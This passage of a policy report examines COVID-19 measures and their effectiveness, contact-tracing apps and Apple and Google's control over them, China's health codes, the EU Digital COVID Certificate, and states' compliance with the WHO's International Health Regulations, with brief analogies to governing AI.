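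Adherence also changed over time, rising for some rules and falling for others. Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues (2021) analysed surveys from 14 countries between March and December 2020. Physical distancing, which is tiring and lonely, gradually declined, while mask-wearing increased. In New Zealand, officials were worried by early August 2020 about research showing a significant fall in compliance, according to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Mechanisms used to improve the response during 2020*. By then the country had gone about three months without a known case of local transmission, so people had some reason to relax.

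### Did the measures reduce infections and deaths?

Governments usually tightened their rules when infections were rising, so a simple comparison between countries can make strict rules look as if they caused outbreaks.

*How much does government's short-term response matter for explaining cross-country variation* (2024) tries to avoid this by scoring 84 countries only on policies they had adopted before their outbreaks began. Its index is a twelve-policy variant of Oxford's. Countries that had acted sooner and more strictly later had fewer confirmed cases per person up to December 2020. Government policy accounted for about 9% of the variation in cases after adjusting for wealth, age, culture and continent.

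That 9% is the share of the variation between countries that the measures explained, not the share of infections they prevented. If every government had adopted the same highly effective measure on the same day, it would have explained none of that variation.

Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020) modelled the spread of the virus directly, working backwards from deaths in 11 European countries to estimate how infections had changed after each measure. They estimated that together the measures had prevented about 3.1 million deaths by 4 May 2020 (range 2.8 to 3.5 million). They compared what happened with a world in which nobody changed their behaviour, and credited government measures with the whole difference. Soltesz, Gustafsson and colleagues (2020) objected that it was impossible to tell from the data which measure had reduced infections, because the countries had introduced them so close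 together.

Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues (2021) used 41 countries, which gave them more variation in timing. They estimated how far each measure reduced the reproduction number, the average number of people whom one patient infects:

| Measure | Estimated reduction in the reproduction number | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting gatherings to 10 people | 42% | 17% to 60% |
| Closing schools and universities | 38% | 16% to 54% |
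| Closing most non-essential businesses | 27% | −3% to 49% |
| Adding a stay-at-home order to the other measures | 13% | −5% to 31% |

The last row is striking because the stay-at-home order was the most coercive of these measures and the one English police worked hardest to explain in March 2020. Governments had usually closed most of the places people might go before issuing one.

Banholzer, Feuerriegel and Vach (2022), in *Estimating and explaining cross-country variation in the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions*, reused these data for 40 of the countries to ask whether the same measures worked equally well everywhere. In their model, expected new infections in country j on day t are:

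μ = C × exp(α + αⱼ + Σ θₘDₘ)

C is the number of contagious people and α + αⱼ is the country's normal rate of transmission. Each D is 1 if measure m is in force and 0 if not, and θₘ is the effect of that measure. The effects multiply, so if two measures each had a θ of −0.3, either alone would cut new infections by 26% and both together by 45%.

The model could not reliably estimate a separate effect for every measure in every country, because each country had introduced each measure only once in the first wave, often on the same day as another. Banholzer and colleagues therefore assumed that if one measure worked unusually well in a country, all the others did too, by the same amount. On that assumption, measures worked better in Switzerland, New Zealand and Iceland than in Singapore, South Africa and France. They also tended to work better in richer countries with effective governments,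 and worse where households were large and many people worked informally. A street trader who needs each day's earnings to buy food cannot easily obey a stay-at-home order.

The best-known sceptical estimate comes from *Did Lockdowns Work?*, a 2023 meta-analysis by the economists Herby, Jonung and Hanke. They screened thousands of papers and combined the results of those that measured how compulsory rules affected deaths in the first wave. Using studies based on the stringency index, they estimated that the average lockdown in Europe and the United States had reduced COVID-19 deaths by 3.2%, compared with recommendations alone. Studies of individual measures gave a combined figure of 10.7%. The original version, published in January 2022, had a headline estimate of 0.2%.

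Epidemiologists objected as soon as the first version appeared. Samir Bhatt, one of Flaxman's co-authors, pointed out that the economists counted any single compulsory measure as a lockdown, so a mask rule would qualify. Others complained that one paper dominated the weighted average and that the economists had excluded epidemiological models. The economists replied that such models assume, when they should test, that infections would have kept growing without government intervention. The economists also left out studies comparing early lockdowns with late ones, although timing may matter more than anything else.

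The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, published a report in August 2023. A group chaired by Mark Walport, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, commissioned systematic reviews of six kinds of measure. The review of social distancing covered more than 300 studies, nearly all of them observational. Most of the studies found that combinations of measures had slowed transmission, and stricter measures generally had larger effects. The reviewers found no setting where one distancing measure had been used alone, so they could not say with confidence how much each had contributed. The Royal Society did not weigh the measures' benefits against their economic and social harms.

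Much of the difference between the estimates of 3.1 million lives saved and a 3.2% reduction in deaths comes from the choice of comparison. Flaxman and colleagues estimated the effect of everything that changed in March 2020, including what people did on their own out of fear. Herby and his co-authors estimated how much compulsion added to advice. All the changes together could have saved many lives even if compulsion added little, and the American and Scandinavian data on movement suggest that this is roughly what happened in rich countries.

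In March 2020 infections in Britain were doubling every three or four days, so a government that acted a week earlier would have started with about a quarter as many. Based on such modelling, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that locking down a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by July 2020. But the statistician Simon Wood estimated from death records that fatal infections were probably already falling before the lockdown order of 23 March, after a week of official advice and growing alarm (Wood 2021). He also found that they began to fall in Sweden only a day or two later than in Britain. If he is right, stronger advice a week earlier might have saved many of the same people.

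On balance, the evidence is good that sharply reducing contact reduced infections, and that doing it early saved more lives than doing it late. The evidence that legal penalties were necessary to reduce contact is much weaker. New Zealand's border controls are the clearest case for compulsion, because voluntary caution cannot keep a virus out of a country, but their success depended on New Zealand being an island state with no land border.

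### Deaths and costs

Official death counts depend on how many people a country tested. Researchers therefore prefer excess deaths, the number of deaths from all causes minus the number expected in normal times. The WHO estimated 14.9 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021, with a range of 13.3 to 16.6 million. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation estimated 18.2 million for the same period, with a range of 17.1 to 19.6 million. Governments had reported fewer than 6 million COVID-19 deaths. Many poor countries do not register most deaths, so both organizations used models to estimate the missing deaths.

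How the death tolls of the four countries compare depends on the period counted. By the end of 2020, Sweden had recorded about ten times as many COVID-19 deaths per person as Norway or Finland. But most estimates put its excess mortality over 2020 to 2022 among the lowest in Europe. New Zealand's was close to zero, although COVID-19 had caused or contributed to an estimated 5,500 deaths there by the time NZ Royal Commission COVID-19 Lessons Learned reported.

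China is the hardest case. Its government confirmed about 81,000 deaths in hospital between early December 2022 and the end of January 2023, when roughly nine in ten people caught the virus. *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID* (Fung, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to find the real number. Researchers had no national death records, so they had to look for indirect signs. A separate team followed death notices for 10,705 senior academics, officials and politicians, and Stanford SCCEI's *Elite Death Notices Expose the Hidden Toll of China's Zero-COVID Exit* summarises its work.

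| Method | People covered | Estimated excess deaths | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web searches for mourning and funeral terms | All ages | 713,000 | None reported in the review |
| Obituaries | Urban residents | 917,000 | 425,000 to 1.45 million |
| Survey asking about deaths in the family | All ages | 1.35 million | None reported in the review |
| Web searches and obituaries | Aged 30 and over | 1.87 million | 0.71 to 4.43 million |
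| Death notices of the elite | Aged over 65 | At least 1.44 million | Up to 2.56 million |

The three teams that estimated total deaths nationwide got fairly similar figures, from 2.7 to 3.2 million. Their estimates of how many people would have died anyway differed more, partly because they chose different baseline years and one team counted three months instead of two.

Zero-COVID had also postponed infections until most people had been vaccinated. *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*, the source of the lowest estimate in the table, calculates from the same search data that 1.48 million fewer people than expected died while the policy was in force. Subtracting the deaths that followed leaves about 767,000 lives saved. That figure assumes that people searched for funerals at the same rate per death throughout. Stanford SCCEI also finds China's total toll lower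 than that of many comparable countries, but argues that better preparation would have prevented many deaths at the end. The government dropped its controls in winter, when it had too few antiviral drugs and intensive-care beds and protection from booster doses had passed its peak.

The economic costs were also very large. The world economy shrank by about 3% in 2020, and the World Bank estimated that some 70 million more people fell into extreme poverty that year. It is as hard to tell how much of this the rules caused as it is to tell how many lives they saved, and for the same reason. If Swedes cut their spending nearly as much as Danes did, most of Denmark's loss would probably have happened without a lockdown. Anyone who thinks legal orders did little to reduce contact cannot consistently blame them for most of the economic damage.

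School closures are different, because few children would have stayed away for months if their schools had been open. Betthäuser, Bach-Mortensen and Engzell (2023) combined 42 studies from 15 countries and found that pupils had lost about 35% of a normal school year's learning. Children from poorer families lost more.

Governments also spent heavily, sometimes on things with little connection to the virus. *Peters says COVID inquiry vindicates critics of mandates and lockdowns* (Lynch, 2026) reports that New Zealand's NZ$60 billion response fund paid for 821 programmes, about half of which were not directly related to COVID-19. The first phase of the country's inquiry found that officials had applied some vaccine requirements too broadly and for too long, and that the resulting loss of trust in the government might weaken the response to a future pandemic, NZ Herald reported.

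### Willing publics and untested measures

Police could concentrate on a few offenders because most people followed the rules and many helped to enforce them. When New Zealand locked down again in August 2021, police received 10,239 online reports of suspected breaches from the public in little more than a week and charged 79 people, mostly over protests (New Zealand Police, 2021). England's police could not have enforced a lockdown if the public had refused to stay at home. China relied least on consent and posted guards at every gate. Its government still dropped the zero-COVID policy within two weeks of the first large street protests, although Omicron was also spreading out of control by then. National enforcement during the pandemic is therefore a weak precedent for holding a company or a state to a limit on AI that it badly wants to break.

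Governments also imposed these measures before anyone could tell them how well they would work. A 2019 WHO review of such measures for an influenza pandemic rated most of the evidence low or very low in quality. It advised against quarantining people exposed to the virus, and against closing borders in most circumstances. Within months governments had done both, because infections were doubling while they deliberated and a trial would have taken longer than the first wave. Brauner and colleagues published their estimates of each measure's effect in December 2020, when much of Europe was already locking down for a second time.

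## Who set the rules for contact-tracing apps and vaccine certificates?

Health workers usually trace contacts by interviewing patients and calling the people they name. In spring 2020 there were too many patients for this, and patients could not name strangers they had sat near on a bus. Phones could record these encounters more reliably. Apple and Google supplied the operating systems of almost all smartphones, so governments that wanted their citizens' phones to detect one another needed the two companies' help. On 10 April 2020 the companies announced a joint system, later called Exposure Notification, which warned people that they had been near an infected person without telling the authorities who had met whom.

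### How Exposure Notification worked

Google's *Exposure Notification Cryptography Specification* (2020) and Google and Apple's *Exposure Notifications Frequently Asked Questions* (2020) set out the steps:

1. Once a user had switched the system on, the phone generated a new random key every day and kept it secret.
2. From that key and the time, the phone calculated an identifier, which it broadcast over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link. It replaced the identifier every 10 to 20 minutes.
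3. Other phones nearby stored the identifiers they received.
4. If the user tested positive and agreed to share the result, the phone uploaded its recent daily keys, usually up to 14 of them, to the health authority's server. The keys of people who never tested positive stayed on their phones.
5. At least once a day, every participating phone downloaded the newly uploaded keys, recalculated the identifiers that those patients' phones had broadcast, and looked for them among the ones it had stored.
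6. If it found a match, it estimated the risk from the length of the contact and the strength of the signal. The health authority set the threshold for a warning.

In simplified form, the identifier for interval i on day d is:

I = f(K, i)

K is that day's key, and i is one of the day's 144 ten-minute intervals. The function f is public and easy to compute, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from an identifier to the key. A shop that recorded one identifier at ten o'clock and another at eleven could not tell that they came from the same phone, unless the owner later uploaded the key. Even then, the shop could link identifiers only within one day, because the next day's key was unrelated.

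### Central databases and Apple's refusal

Several governments preferred a central design, in which a server did the matching. Patients using Singapore's TraceTogether, one of the first contact-tracing apps, were asked to upload the identifiers their phones had received. The health ministry could turn these into names and phone numbers and call the contacts itself. PEPP-PT, a European consortium, proposed a similar system in which health authorities would generate everyone's identifiers. *SpreadMeNot* (2020), a paper proposing a rival protocol, objected that anyone who held the authorities' keys could track every registered citizen.

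Central apps also had a practical problem on iPhones, because Apple restricted ordinary apps' use of Bluetooth while the phone was locked or the user was in another app, which is most of the time. Apple refused to relax this restriction for central designs. Apps built on Exposure Notification avoided the problem, but governments had to accept Apple and Google's conditions to use the system. Under the terms that Google (2020) issued on 4 May, only a public health authority could publish or commission an app, normally one per country. The app could not ask for the phone's location, and users had to be free to delete it. Governments could not use the app for law enforcement or to punish people who broke quarantine.

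Germany's government still backed PEPP-PT on Friday 24 April 2020, but by Sunday it had switched to the decentralised approach. DW's *Germany U-turns on coronavirus app* (2020) attributed the change to pressure over privacy. Silicon Republic's *Apple's refusal to budge sees Germany favour decentralised contact tracing* (2020) reported that a government source had told Reuters that Apple's refusal forced the change. Both probably mattered, since privacy campaigners and Apple were pushing for the same approach.

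The British government held out longer and tested a central app on the Isle of Wight. BBC's *UK virus-tracing app switches to Apple-Google model* reported that the app detected about 75% of nearby Android phones but only 4% of iPhones. The Apple and Google system detected 99% of both but was worse at judging distance, and sometimes could not distinguish a phone in a pocket one metre away from one in a hand three metres away. On 18 June the government abandoned its own design. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, said, "Our app won't work because Apple won't change that system." PoliticsHome's *Matt Hancock says people will have to 'self-declare'* reported that he also complained that the companies' limits would make it harder for the health service to spot local flare-ups.

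France kept a centralized contact-tracing app instead of adopting Apple and Google's system. The companies could not stop a determined government from doing this, but the app worked badly on iPhones as a result.

Apple and Google also enforced their terms after launch. In April 2021 they blocked an update to the app for England and Wales because it would have asked infected users to upload a list of the venues they had visited. The government had to release the update without that feature. The WHO had no comparable power to make a government withdraw a travel ban.

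### How many infections the apps prevented

The app for England and Wales came out on 24 September 2020 and had more than 10 million users within days. Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023) followed its first year in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*. Active users peaked at 18 million in July 2021, or 38% of people aged 16 and over, after many venues had begun requiring visitors to check in. But some users switched off contact tracing, and the number of phones with it enabled never exceeded 13.9 million. In Germany, people had downloaded the national app 26.2 million times by March 2021, though downloads overstate use because people delete apps and replace phones.

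Kendall and colleagues estimated that contact tracing through the app had prevented about 1 million cases in the first year, with a range of 450,000 to 1.4 million, and about 9,600 deaths, with a range of 4,600 to 13,000. For each day they multiplied five quantities:

| Quantity | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|
| Number of people notified | App data, about 7 million over the year |
| Share of them who were infected | Positive tests that users entered after a notification |
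| Share of the infectious period left before the person learnt of the risk some other way | App data on delays, plus assumptions |
| Reduction in risky contacts after a notification | Assumed to be 60% at first and 40% once the Delta variant had spread |
| Further cases that the person's infections would have led to | A model of each wave of the epidemic |

Suppose the app notifies 1,000 people and 6% of them are infected. If those 60 people have half of their infectious period left and cut their risky contacts by 60%, the app prevents as much transmission as if 18 of them had never passed the virus on. If each of the 18 would have started a chain of ten cases, the app prevents 180 cases. The 6% is realistic for autumn 2020, but the half of the infectious period and the ten cases per chain are only illustrative.

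The estimate is weakest on how people behaved after a notification. The app collected only anonymous totals, so researchers could not see who had stayed at home, and much of the wide range comes from that uncertainty. Some of the researchers worked for the public agency that ran the app or for an engineering firm that had helped build it, and both organisations had an interest in a good result.

Some independent evidence supports a real effect. When developers changed the app's settings at the end of October 2020, notifications per infected user rose by a factor of 2.9, and the estimated preventive effect per infected user rose by a similar factor. Users who had recently received a notification were also consistently more likely than other users to report a positive test, usually with at least three times the odds. So the app could identify people at higher risk, even though it measured distance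 poorly.

### Should Apple and Google have decided?

In *A Critique of the Google Apple Exposure Notification (GAEN) Framework*, Hoepman (2020) argued that Apple and Google had used their control over phones to decide how much health ministries could know about the epidemic, taking that decision away from elected governments. The system asked each person for consent, but he thought individual consent was the wrong standard in a public health emergency. The system also kept authorities from learning what kinds of contact spread the virus, knowledge that might have let them restrict fewer people.

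His other worry was surveillance. Apple and Google had put the matching software into the operating system, so users could not delete it as they could an app. A dishonest app could secretly report each match to a central server, and the software would not prevent this. Users therefore depended on the two companies to vet the apps and to keep vetting them.

The companies replied that they had consulted health experts and put privacy at the centre of the design. Singapore's experience supports that emphasis on privacy. Its ministers had assured the public that TraceTogether data would be used only for contact tracing. In January 2021 the government disclosed that police could obtain the data for criminal investigations, and Parliament then passed a law limiting this to serious crimes. Exposure Notification, by contrast, produced no central list of contacts that police could demand. The decentralised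 design was only partly a corporate invention, as it closely resembled DP-3T, a protocol that university researchers, many of them in Switzerland, published in April 2020 because they distrusted PEPP-PT.

The complaint about who decided still stands, even though the outcome was good for privacy. If the companies had chosen a more intrusive design, governments would have had the same difficulty overruling them. Google's terms did not even specify which country's courts would hear a dispute with a non-US government.

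### China's health codes

Governments in China used health codes, shown in phone apps, to control where people could go. Hangzhou introduced one of the first in February 2020, with help from Ant, the payments affiliate of the technology company Alibaba. Other cities soon followed, and most people used the codes inside Alipay or WeChat, apps they already had.

Users registered with their name and national identity number and answered questions about their health and travel. Local authorities combined the answers with other records, such as test results and places visited. The app then displayed a coloured code. Green let the holder move around, while yellow or red usually meant quarantine. Guards checked the codes at stations, shops and housing compounds. The system did not depend on phones detecting one another over Bluetooth, so Apple's restriction gave the company no influence over it.

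The rules for China's health codes varied between cities, and people often could not find out why their code had changed. At first some places refused to recognise codes from elsewhere, and the national government spent much of 2020 trying to make the codes compatible. The number of infections they prevented is hard to estimate, because China used them together with mass testing and the sealing of housing blocks.

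The best-documented abuse happened in Zhengzhou in June 2022. Several rural banks in Henan province had frozen withdrawals, and customers planned to travel to the city to protest. Many found their codes had turned red, although they had no known contact with the virus. After a public outcry, the city's disciplinary authorities said that officials had given 1,317 depositors red codes without authorisation, and punished five officials. Months earlier, a human rights lawyer, Xie Yang, had said that his code turned red at an airport after police told him not to visit a dissident's mother.

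A few officials could do this because the codes linked identities, movements and permission to travel. In Exposure Notification, the server received no data on who had been warned, and a warning did not restrict anyone's movements.

### The EU Digital COVID Certificate

By early 2021 European governments were demanding test results from travellers, and vaccinated people wanted an exemption. Border guards had no easy way to check a document from a foreign laboratory. On 17 March the European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed a common certificate of vaccination, a negative test or recovery from COVID-19. National officials had been working on the technical details since November 2020. The European Parliament and the member states adopted the certificate law on 14 June, and it applied from 1 July.

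The certificate was a QR code, on paper or on a phone, that contained the holder's name, date of birth and medical details. The issuing authority signed it digitally with a private key, which it kept secret, and anyone could check the signature with the matching public key. If a traveller changed one digit of the vaccination date, the check failed. States sent their public keys to a central server, the EU Gateway, and verification apps in other states downloaded them. A guard in Lisbon could then check a certificate from Helsinki without contacting anyone in Finland. The states exchanged no personal data through the Gateway and kept no EU-wide database of certificates.

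A valid signature proved only that an authorised body had issued the record. Corrupt health workers could still register vaccinations that had never taken place, and in October 2021 validly signed certificates in the name of Adolf Hitler appeared online. In March 2022 the Commission set up an automatic exchange of lists of cancelled certificates through the Gateway, but it left each state to decide how to get those lists to its own checking apps.

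The law required any state that exempted certificate holders from its travel restrictions to accept other members' certificates on the same terms. It did not require anyone to be vaccinated or any state to restrict travel. A state that wanted to impose extra restrictions on holders had to inform the Commission and the other members 48 hours in advance, whereas the IHR let governments explain a border measure up to 48 hours after it took effect. Governments could also use the certificate domestically if national law allowed it, and most did, typically for entry to restaurants and events.

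Member states had issued more than 2.2 billion certificates by 31 October 2022, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2022). About 1.4 billion were for vaccination, 661 million for tests and 96 million for recovery. Seventeen member states still required one from EU travellers in March 2022, and none did by August. The Commission credits the certificate with helping states lift restrictions together, which they had failed to do in 2020. But by 2022 most people had some immunity and the Omicron variant was causing milder illness, so governments had good reasons to drop the requirement anyway. The law establishing the certificate expired on 30 June 2023.

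### Why the certificate spread beyond Europe

Countries outside the EU had no duty to join, yet 51 non-EU countries and territories eventually connected to the system. Their citizens could use their national certificates in the EU, and tourists from Europe could visit those countries more easily. The Commission published the specifications and software for free. It asked each applicant to complete a security and data protection assessment first and to accept EU certificates in return, although the law did not require reciprocity. It did not connect countries that failed to meet the requirements.

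Joining the EU's COVID certificate system required little from members and benefited them at once, and each new member made the system more useful. A checking app could detect forgeries in seconds, so members did not need inspectors to do it. They also kept control over their own policies. An EU state had to accept certificates for EU-authorised vaccines, but it could turn away someone with a vaccine that only the WHO had approved, such as China's Sinovac, even if the certificate was genuine.

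Exposure Notification, unlike the EU's COVID certificate, spread because Apple and Google controlled the phone operating systems, much as a few firms control the supply of AI chips. Governments that rejected the two companies' terms got a worse product, and Britain gave up the central database it wanted under that pressure. The EU certificate never had to overcome that kind of resistance from a government, and the United States, China and India did not connect to it.

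When the EU law expired, the WHO took over the technology as the basis of its Global Digital Health Certification Network. According to the WHO's *Global Digital Health Certification Network*, participating states voluntarily submit their public keys to a directory that the WHO manages, and the WHO has no access to anyone's health records. The network is meant to support other documents too, starting with digital versions of the international vaccination certificates that some countries require for yellow fever. The 2024 amendments to the IHR also provide for digital certificates. But no country now admits travellers on the basis of a COVID-19 certificate, so states have less reason to join quickly. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, puts the network's membership at over 80 countries, hardly more than the 78 countries and territories that the EU system had connected within two years.

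## Did states keep their promises to the World Health Organization, and who checked?

Under the International Health Regulations (IHR), states had promised to report dangerous outbreaks to the WHO, answer its questions within a day, build the capacity to detect and contain epidemics, and justify severe travel restrictions within 48 hours. Compliance with each duty was patchy. The WHO had no inspectors of its own, so it learnt of most breaches from the governments responsible or from the news.

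### Outbreak reports and the 24-hour rule

States often answered the WHO late before COVID-19. In 2019, European states met the 24-hour deadline for answering its verification requests 84% of the time, but the rate was 48% in South-East Asia and 40% in the Americas. The WHO's yearly report on how states apply the treaty, *Informe anual sobre la aplicación del Reglamento Sanitario Internacional (2005)* (2020), gives these figures and also describes long delays in notifying outbreaks. The WHO found considerable delays of both kinds again in 2020.

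A government may answer late because its officials need days to reach a remote district and test samples, or because it is hiding something, and the WHO cannot easily tell which in those first days. It therefore relies heavily on other sources. It has estimated that more than 60% of first reports of outbreaks reach it informally, through channels such as news stories and online posts. It learnt of the pneumonia in Wuhan this way, before China had notified it.

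Whether China then answered in time depends on which date is used for the WHO's request. The Independent Panel's chronology puts the formal request and China's reply on the same day, 3 January 2020. According to the WHO's own timeline, it first asked for information on 1 January, which would make the reply about a day late. China's omissions mattered more than the timing of its reply. In recordings of internal meetings that January, obtained by the Associated Press, WHO officials complained that China was giving them data only minutes before state television broadcast it, while in public the WHO was praising China for its openness. WHO officials depended on Chinese cooperation for nearly everything they knew, and apparently feared losing it.

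### States that grade themselves

States had until June 2012 to build the "core capacities" the IHR requires, such as laboratories, disease surveillance and trained staff at ports. They could ask to extend the deadline to as late as 2016, and they faced no penalty for missing it. By November 2014, 64 states said they had met the standard, 81 had asked for a second extension and 48 had not told the WHO either way.

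The WHO's main source on these capacities is an annual report in which each government grades itself. The treaty requires governments to send the report, but using the standard questionnaire is voluntary, according to the WHO's regional body for the Americas (PAHO, 2021). For 2018, 191 of the 196 states bound by the treaty reported. For 2019, 166 had reported by 20 April 2020, and the WHO attributed the drop partly to the pandemic. By that date, every African state had reported, but only 48% of states in the Western Pacific had.

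A government that grades itself may exaggerate its capacities to look compliant or understate them to attract aid, so in 2016 the WHO introduced the joint external evaluation. The government first scores itself. A team of foreign experts then visits for about a week, questions officials and agrees with them on a final score from 1 to 5 for each capacity. This is verification in the stricter sense, except that a government has to invite the evaluators and can dispute a score before anyone publishes it. By February 2020, 112 states had volunteered. Together with simulation exercises and reviews of past outbreaks, these evaluations suggested that countries were better at detecting outbreaks than at responding to them.

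### Preparedness scores and deaths

The pandemic tested whether such scores predicted how well countries would cope. The best known came from the Global Health Security Index, which two American organisations, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, published in October 2019. It ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second out of 195 countries. Both went on to have some of the highest death rates among rich countries.

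Haider and colleagues (2020) compared the index and the WHO's external evaluations with early COVID-19 outcomes in 181 countries, and found that neither predicted how fast a country detected the virus or how many people died. Such comparisons are unfair to well-prepared countries, which test more people and so record more of their deaths. These countries also tend to be richer and have older populations, and COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people.

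Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) tried to correct for both problems. They started from estimated excess deaths instead of reported ones, and calculated what they called a comparative mortality ratio:

CMR = D / Σ (Nₐ × rₐ)

D is a country's estimated excess deaths, Nₐ is the number of its people in age group a, and rₐ is the death rate for that age group in a reference country. A ratio of 1 means the country did as well as the reference country would have done with the same age structure. Suppose a young country has 1,000 excess deaths when the reference rates would give 500, and an old country of the same size has 3,000 when they would give 6,000. The young country's ratio is 2 and the old country's is 0.5, even though the old country has three times as many excess deaths per person.

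On this measure, countries with higher scores on the index did better, even after allowing for income. But the result is fragile, because it held with excess death estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) and not with those from the WHO or The Economist, which rely more heavily on reported COVID-19 deaths. Several of the researchers worked for organisations that produce the index.

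Even after correcting for under-reporting, preparedness scores do not always predict outcomes. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) used IHME estimates of infections and deaths in 177 countries, and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Trust predicted infections better. They calculated that, if the link were causal, raising trust between citizens everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have prevented about 40% of infections, and doing the same for trust in government about 13%. Trust goes with many other things that are good for a country, so those numbers are probably too high. Still, the preparedness indexes gave countries points for their laboratories but had no reliable way to score whether leaders would listen to them.

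### Who reported their travel restrictions

When the WHO advised against travel restrictions on 30 January 2020, more than 60% of its member states already had some travel measure in force, though often only health screening. According to Worsnop, Kamradt-Scott and colleagues in *Legal compliance is not enough*, all 194 members eventually adopted some form of restriction, and about half closed their borders completely at some point in the first year.

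Many governments did not at first report their travel restrictions to the WHO. WHO's *Novel Coronavirus(2019-nCoV) Situation Report* (2020) for 7 February lists 72 states with restrictions, which staff had identified from media reports and official statements as well as formal reports. Only 23 of them had reported officially. In March, Think Global Health, an online magazine, counted 96 states and territories with restrictions on China alone, when 45 states had reported measures of any kind. The gap then narrowed. WHO's *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020) for 27 March counts 136 reporting states, and Chatham House's *Does Restricting Travel During a Pandemic Work?* (2020) estimates that about 150 countries had restrictions by the end of the month.

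| Date in 2020 | Known to have restrictions | Had reported to the WHO |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | 72 states | 23 states |
| About 12 March | 96 states and territories, counting only restrictions on China | 45 states |
| End of March | About 150 countries | 136 states |

The two columns are not strictly comparable, because states did not have to report minor restrictions, but the shortfall of 49 states in early February is too large for that to explain. The later figures also make compliance look slightly better than it was, because 22 of the 136 reports came from African countries whose supporting documents had not yet arrived. The WHO's totals don't include how quickly states reported, so the share that met the 48-hour deadline is unknown.

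States that gave reasons for their restrictions mostly cited uncertainty about the virus, the lack of a vaccine or treatment, and the weakness of their own hospitals, which small island states stressed. On 6 and 17 February, the WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, wrote to all members asking them to keep any restrictions short and proportionate. The WHO also asked some governments to justify their measures, but an official would not say which ones, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Head Praises China Response To Coronavirus Emergency*. Publicity was the only sanction the WHO had, and it chose not to use it. It sent member states a weekly list of restrictions through a secure website that the public could not see.

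Governments had behaved differently only months earlier. The WHO recorded no travel or trade restrictions in response to the Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which it had declared a PHEIC in July 2019, although Rwanda did close a border crossing for a few hours. Ebola rarely spreads far by air travel, so most governments gave up nothing by following the WHO's advice against restrictions.

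### Were the restrictions illegal?

A government that closed its border and never told the WHO plainly broke Article 43. The legality of the closures themselves is much harder to judge, because it depends on which alternatives were "reasonably available" and what level of health protection was "appropriate", and the treaty does not specify who decides either.

In early 2020, 16 specialists in global health law argued that many of the travel restrictions were unlawful, because neither the science nor the WHO's advice supported them and measures such as contact tracing would have been less intrusive. Other lawyers replied that Article 43 leaves governments some discretion, particularly with a new virus. Forman and Habibi (2022), in *Revisiting the Legality of Travel Restrictions Under International Law During COVID-19*, conclude that the dispute is unresolved. Both were among the 16 specialists,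 and they still think that a government must assess the risk and weigh alternatives before acting, but they accept that the evidence has changed since 2020.

Some of that evidence favours the governments. China's closure of Wuhan prevented an estimated 77% of the cases that travellers would have carried abroad. A review of 62 studies found that cross-border restrictions delayed outbreaks by up to 85 days, although most of the studies were models and the evidence was low quality. Samoa and Tonga shut their borders in March 2020 and had no community outbreak until early 2022, after most adults had been vaccinated. The WHO (2020) itself advised in late February that short restrictions might give a country a few days to prepare, and by July it was telling governments to be careful about lifting them.

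A travel restriction works best before the virus has arrived, which is when a government knows least about it. A strict demand for scientific proof would therefore rule out travel bans when they might help. But the delay from a ban helps only if the government uses it to prepare. The United States restricted entry from China at the start of February but had no working national testing system for most of that month. Genetic studies later traced most of New York's first wave to Europe, which the American restrictions did not cover until mid-March.

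Worsnop and colleagues suggest judging restrictions by the purpose of the International Health Regulations (IHR) instead of their wording. By that standard, some measures fail even if they were technically legal. Paraguay suspended visas for Chinese citizens wherever they lived, so a Chinese student living in Madrid could not get a visa but a Spaniard living in Wuhan could. The United States banned arrivals from most of continental Europe in March but at first exempted the United Kingdom, which also had a serious outbreak. Bans on exporting masks did great harm but did not fall under the IHR, because the treaty covers only procedures against the spread of disease.

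Worsnop and colleagues doubt that clearer wording would solve this. States often choose vague treaty terms so that they can agree now and interpret the text in their own favour later. Even after the SARS epidemic of 2003, when the WHO's reputation was high, they refused to commit to following its recommendations. Most could therefore go against the WHO's advice in 2020 and still claim to have kept the treaty.

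### The price of reporting Omicron

The International Health Regulations (IHR) limit travel bans partly to encourage governments to report outbreaks. Chatham House explains that a government has a reason not to report an outbreak if it expects other countries to cut off its flights and tourists.

On 25 November 2021, South African scientists announced a new variant of the coronavirus, which the WHO named Omicron the next day. Governments began banning travel from South Africa and its neighbours within hours, and more than 30 had done so within days, although the WHO urged them not to. The South African government called the bans "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". Dutch officials later found the variant in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, so it was already in Europe before South Africa's announcement. Britain removed all eleven African countries from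 its travel red list in mid-December because Omicron was by then spreading widely at home.

Forman and Habibi think the bans will very likely discourage other countries from reporting. Their prediction is persuasive, but South Africa lost flights for announcing the Beta variant in December 2020 and still reported Omicron promptly a year later. Britain announced the Alpha variant, also in December 2020, and more than 40 countries banned its travellers. In both countries, university scientists did much of the sequencing and could hardly have kept the results secret. The bans are more likely to influence a government that controls its scientists closely, and outsiders would find it hard to detect the outbreaks it chose not to report.

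The same problem would arise under any agreement that relies on AI developers or their governments to report the hazards they discover. If only the first to report a hazard loses business over it, the others learn to look for hazards less carefully.

### Genetic sequences, shared without an obligation

States and scientists did far better at sharing genetic sequences of the virus, which the IHR did not expressly require. Once a laboratory publishes a sequence, others can design tests and vaccines without a sample of the virus.

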